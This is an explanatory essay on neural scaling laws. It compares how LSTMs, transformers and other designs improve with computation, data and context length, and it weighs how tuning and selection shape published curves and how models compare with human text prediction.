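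More text hardly helps a bigram model. Its table has about 33 million pairs, and the counting formula for random walks implies that its loss is within about 0.002 nats of its floor after ten billion tokens. The loss approaches that floor smoothly, along a power law with exponent 1, but the floor is well above human loss, which Cover and King's betting experiments put at roughly 3.7 to 4.0 nats per token.

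A table that uses more previous tokens has a lower loss floor but needs far more data. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a model that uses the two previous tokens has 2.5 billion possible contexts to learn.

LSTMs have a less rigid limit. An LSTM reads one token at a time and updates a fixed-length list of numbers that stores what it has read. A transformer's attention can go back to any earlier token in its context window. Kaplan and colleagues trained both designs on the same text with contexts of 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of the context as well as the transformers did, but they stopped improving after fewer than 100 tokens. The transformers' loss kept falling through the whole context, roughly as a power of the token's position.

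This is a plateau in the use of context, but if larger LSTMs cannot overcome it, it implies a higher floor for the average loss. More parameters and training text can only improve predictions from the information that the network uses. On Wikipedia articles, Cagnetta's team found that the gap to the lowest possible loss shrinks as context length to the power −0.265. If that holds for longer contexts, the gap is about 1.8 times as large for a predictor that uses 100 tokens as for one that uses 1,000.

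A network with a more limited design can still do better on part of the task. Kaplan and colleagues also trained transformers with a context of only eight tokens. Even modestly sized ones predicted the earliest tokens better than the largest models with a 1,024-token context, because they could devote all their capacity to those tokens.

### An advantage that grows with scale

Hestness found that changing a network's design mostly shifts the curve without changing its slope, but he did not test transformers. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues compared a one-layer LSTM with two transformers on web text. One transformer had modern components, and the other used older versions of four of them. The networks had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the team tuned the learning rate separately for each design.

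| Design | Exponent for computation | Fitted loss at 10^16 operations | Fitted loss at 10^17 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 5.26 | 4.78 |
| Older transformer | 0.089 | 4.72 | 4.20 |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 4.70 | 4.16 |

The two transformers have almost the same slope, so the newer components mostly lower the constant in the scaling law. The LSTM falls further behind as computation grows. It needed about 8 times as much computation as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3 nats, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4.

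Extending the curves to a typical large training run of 2023 (1.3 × 10^22 operations) gives a factor of 352 for the older transformer, even after allowing for Kaplan's less efficient mix of parameters and text. This extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, so small errors in the exponents change the result greatly. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that all the improvements together, including the transformer, had made training 3,360 times as efficient by 2023. When they changed the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, this estimate ranged from 485 to 35,860. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the claim that algorithmic progress has favoured large scales as conclusively shown. The evidence for that claim is good, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

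The fits also leave some doubt about whether the LSTM has a smaller exponent or a higher floor. Gundlach's team subtracted a floor of 1.9 nats from every loss before measuring the slopes. A curve with the modern transformer's exponent and a floor of 2.70 nats would stay within about 0.015 nats of their LSTM curve from 10^16 to 10^18 operations. When they estimated the floor from the data, they allowed only values between 1.3 and 2.2 nats. The best value for the LSTM was close to 1.9, not at the upper limit, which is some evidence for the smaller exponent.

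The setup may also understate the LSTM's difficulty with long texts, since each training sequence had only 128 tokens. But training passed error signals back through only 32 tokens at a time, which may have made longer patterns harder for the LSTM to learn.

### Ten designs with one training recipe

In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) compared ten designs at several sizes. They trained more than 100 models, with 15 million to 40 billion parameters, on the same web text for the same number of updates. The table gives the losses for five of the designs.

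| Design | Tiny | Small | Base | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 2.47 | 2.02 | 1.75 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| Evolved Transformer (found by automated search) | 2.45 | 2.04 | 1.79 | 1.62 | 1.55 |
| LConv (convolutions in place of attention) | 2.50 | 2.10 | 1.95 | 1.76 | 1.75 |
| Performer (a cheaper form of attention) | 2.88 | 2.44 | 2.23 | 2.16 | not trained |
| MLP-Mixer (fixed mixing of positions in the encoder) | not trained | 2.15 | 1.90 | 1.73 | 1.61 |

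At the smallest size, the Evolved Transformer was slightly ahead of the standard transformer, and LConv was only 0.03 nats behind. At the largest size, LConv was 0.26 nats behind and had stopped improving, even though its largest model had three times as many parameters as the next largest. Performer improved half as much as the standard transformer between the base and large sizes. These differences would not have shown up in a comparison at the smallest size alone.

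LConv's apparent plateau rests on its last step alone, which is weak evidence. The largest LConv model may have trained badly, since Tay and colleagues used a recipe that closely followed earlier work on transformers and did not tune it for each design. They also fitted straight lines without a floor, so a shallower slope could mean either a smaller exponent or a higher floor.

A design can also be worse than another in ways that its loss curve does not show. The XL version of Funnel Transformer, which shortens its input as it passes through the layers, had the same loss as the large standard transformer, 1.61. But after further training on language-understanding tasks, it scored 68.0 on the SuperGLUE test, compared with 78.3 for the standard design. MLP-Mixer's loss fell steadily with size, but its score on GLUE, a similar test, dropped from 65.4 for the small model to 57.3 for the XL one.

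### Shallow networks and hierarchical data

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) introduced the random hierarchy model, an artificial task that isolates the layered structure of language. The task generates each example by replacing a class label with a group of s symbols, chosen from m interchangeable groups. It then replaces each of those symbols in the same way, and so on for L levels. The network receives only the s^L symbols at the bottom level and has to predict the label.

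In experiments, deep networks needed a number of examples proportional to m^L. The correlations between groups of bottom symbols and the label become detectable at the same amount of data. A deep network can use those correlations to learn which groups are interchangeable, and then treat them alike. A shallow network appears to need about m^(s^L) examples. The table shows both numbers for s = 2 and m = 4, leaving out a factor for the number of classes.

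| Levels | Symbols in the input | Examples for a deep network | Examples for a shallow network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 256 |
| 3 | 8 | 64 | 65,536 |
| 4 | 16 | 256 | 4.3 billion |
| 7 | 128 | 16,384 | about 10^77 |

The later paper *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) describes this separation as a conjecture based on numerical results and heuristic arguments, and adds that some hierarchical functions may be hard even for deep networks. Cagnetta's theory of text predicts a similar disadvantage for models with fixed features, such as kernel methods.

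The shallow network would eventually learn the task with enough examples, so it has no plateau in the strict sense. But its curve would look flat in any experiment, because nobody could supply 10^77 examples. Branwen had feared this kind of absurd growth in the number of examples needed for language models.

### Two layers and a hundred tokens

Given these results, one might expect a transformer with two layers to scale badly on text. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, such a network, with a context of only 100 tokens, had this fitted loss:

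L(N, D) = 2.80 + 507 / N^0.365 + 20,094 / D^0.503

These exponents imply that the reducible loss falls with computation to the power −0.21, slightly faster than the −0.18 the team got by refitting Hoffmann's much larger models. In separate runs, going from two layers to four left the parameter exponent at about 0.5 and lowered the data exponent from 0.41 to 0.36. So the ordinary scaling curve does not require a deep network or a long context.

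The floor, however, is almost a full nat lower in the same refit of Hoffmann's runs, at 1.82. The two projects used different text and tokenizers, so this difference isn't a clean measure of what the small design lacks. Still, a context of only 100 tokens must raise the floor somewhat, and an observer couldn't tell that from the slope.

For this restricted network with 200 million parameters and ten billion training tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 3.5 nats, which is below the human range from Cover and King's bets. This suggests that a design with a serious limitation can still pass human level at predicting tokens, though the comparison is as rough as the earlier ones between old and new texts.

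The results on text and on the hierarchical task are compatible. Success on the hierarchical task depends entirely on the label at the top of the tree. Text contains many short-range patterns that a shallow network can learn, and its deeper structure contributes little to the average loss.

The training rule can change the exponents too. For natural text, Barkeshli's team measured a parameter exponent of 0.35 with standard settings and 0.5 with maximal update parameterisation, which adjusts the starting values and learning rates so that wide and narrow networks change their features by similar amounts. The team calls this evidence preliminary, and the context length and batch size also differed between the runs. The data exponent fell as the parameter exponent rose, so the implied exponent for computation only went from 0.21 to 0.22. *Implicit bias produces neural scaling laws in learning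 curves* (2025) also reports the same set of laws across architectures and datasets, with exponents that depend on the details.

### How much selection can explain

Scaling may look regular because researchers tune their runs, publish the good ones and abandon designs that level off. There is evidence for each part of this. Kaplan and colleagues left out their largest models when fitting loss against model size because these had not finished training, though they report that including them changes little. When Barkeshli's team refitted Hoffmann's results, they dropped the five runs with the highest losses, out of 245, as probable training failures. Tay and colleagues suggest that most leading language models may use fairly plain transformers because a new design might scale badly.

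Tuning probably accounts for much of the low scatter. When Gundlach and colleagues trained a small LSTM with the dropout settings recommended in earlier work (dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training), its loss was 6.5 nats. Without dropout, its loss was 5.9 nats. That difference is larger than the improvement from a tenfold increase in computation on the LSTM's fitted curve. If researchers left such choices to chance, their points would not lie on a neat line. Tay used one recipe for every design, and the results are less regular. For example, LConv's loss fell by 0.40, 0.15, 0.19 and 0.01 nats at successive sizes.

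But tuning does not produce the underlying trend. It brings each network closer to the best loss it can reach, so the tuned losses can vary smoothly with scale only if the best losses do too. Rejected designs also have smooth curves. The LSTM was not abandoned for having a jagged curve, since a power law accounts for 98% of the variation in Gundlach's LSTM results, compared with 99.9% for the modern transformer.

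A poor training recipe can also give a smooth curve with the wrong slope. Gundlach and colleagues calculated what would happen if a developer divided computation between network size and training text as Kaplan advised, but Hoffmann's formula were true. At 10^19 operations, the developer would waste almost no computation. At 1.3 × 10^22, training would take 3.7 times as much computation as necessary, and at 10^24 their formula gives a factor of about 18. The loss would still fall smoothly towards 1.69, but the training text would grow so slowly that the exponent for computation would eventually drop from 0.15 to about 0.08. The published exponents therefore depend partly on good tuning, and better tuning could change them. In experiments by Barkeshli's team, the results for natural language depended less on careful tuning than those for random graphs.

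Selection explains more about the missing plateau. If researchers try many designs and keep one that continues to improve, that design will naturally have no plateau in the range where they compared it. But if selection were the whole explanation, it would be surprising for the design to keep improving far beyond that range, because nobody could have chosen it for results at scales that nobody had yet tried. Transformers did keep improving. GPT-3 stayed on the trend of much smaller models, and OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss in advance. Unpublished failures could weaken this argument, but these forecasts would still have been successful.

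### What it could mean to be worse than the brain

The best-supported criticism of transformers is that they need far more text than a child does. If a network needed 1,000 times as much text to reach any given loss, the constant in the data term of Hoffmann's formula would be about 7 times as large, but the exponent and the floor would not change.

Built-in structure may have a similar effect in vision. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) measures how closely the internal activity of image networks matches that of the primate visual system. Convolutional networks, which are designed on the assumption that nearby pixels belong together, match it fairly well even before training. More flexible networks need more data to match it equally well, but the differences shrink with extensive training on large datasets. The study measures resemblance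 to a brain, not prediction error, but it is an example of how more data can largely make up for a lack of built-in structure.

A brain might have a larger exponent than a network as well as a better constant, so that its advantage would grow with experience. The comparison with children does not rule this out. To find out, researchers would need to measure the loss of human learners after very different amounts of language, in the same way as they measure a model's. Nobody has these measurements, and nobody can vary the size of a brain as Kaplan varied the size of a network. The experiments show that the transformer's exponents depend on its design and training, so there is no reason to regard them as the best possible.

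Transformers may well have a loss floor above the true unpredictability of text, because their context is limited or all their layers share some errors. But for the average loss on text, that floor must be lower than the losses they have already reached, which are below the available estimates for people. This argument does not extend to tasks such as reasoning, which barely affect the average loss. Tay's comparisons show that designs with equal losses can differ widely on other tests.
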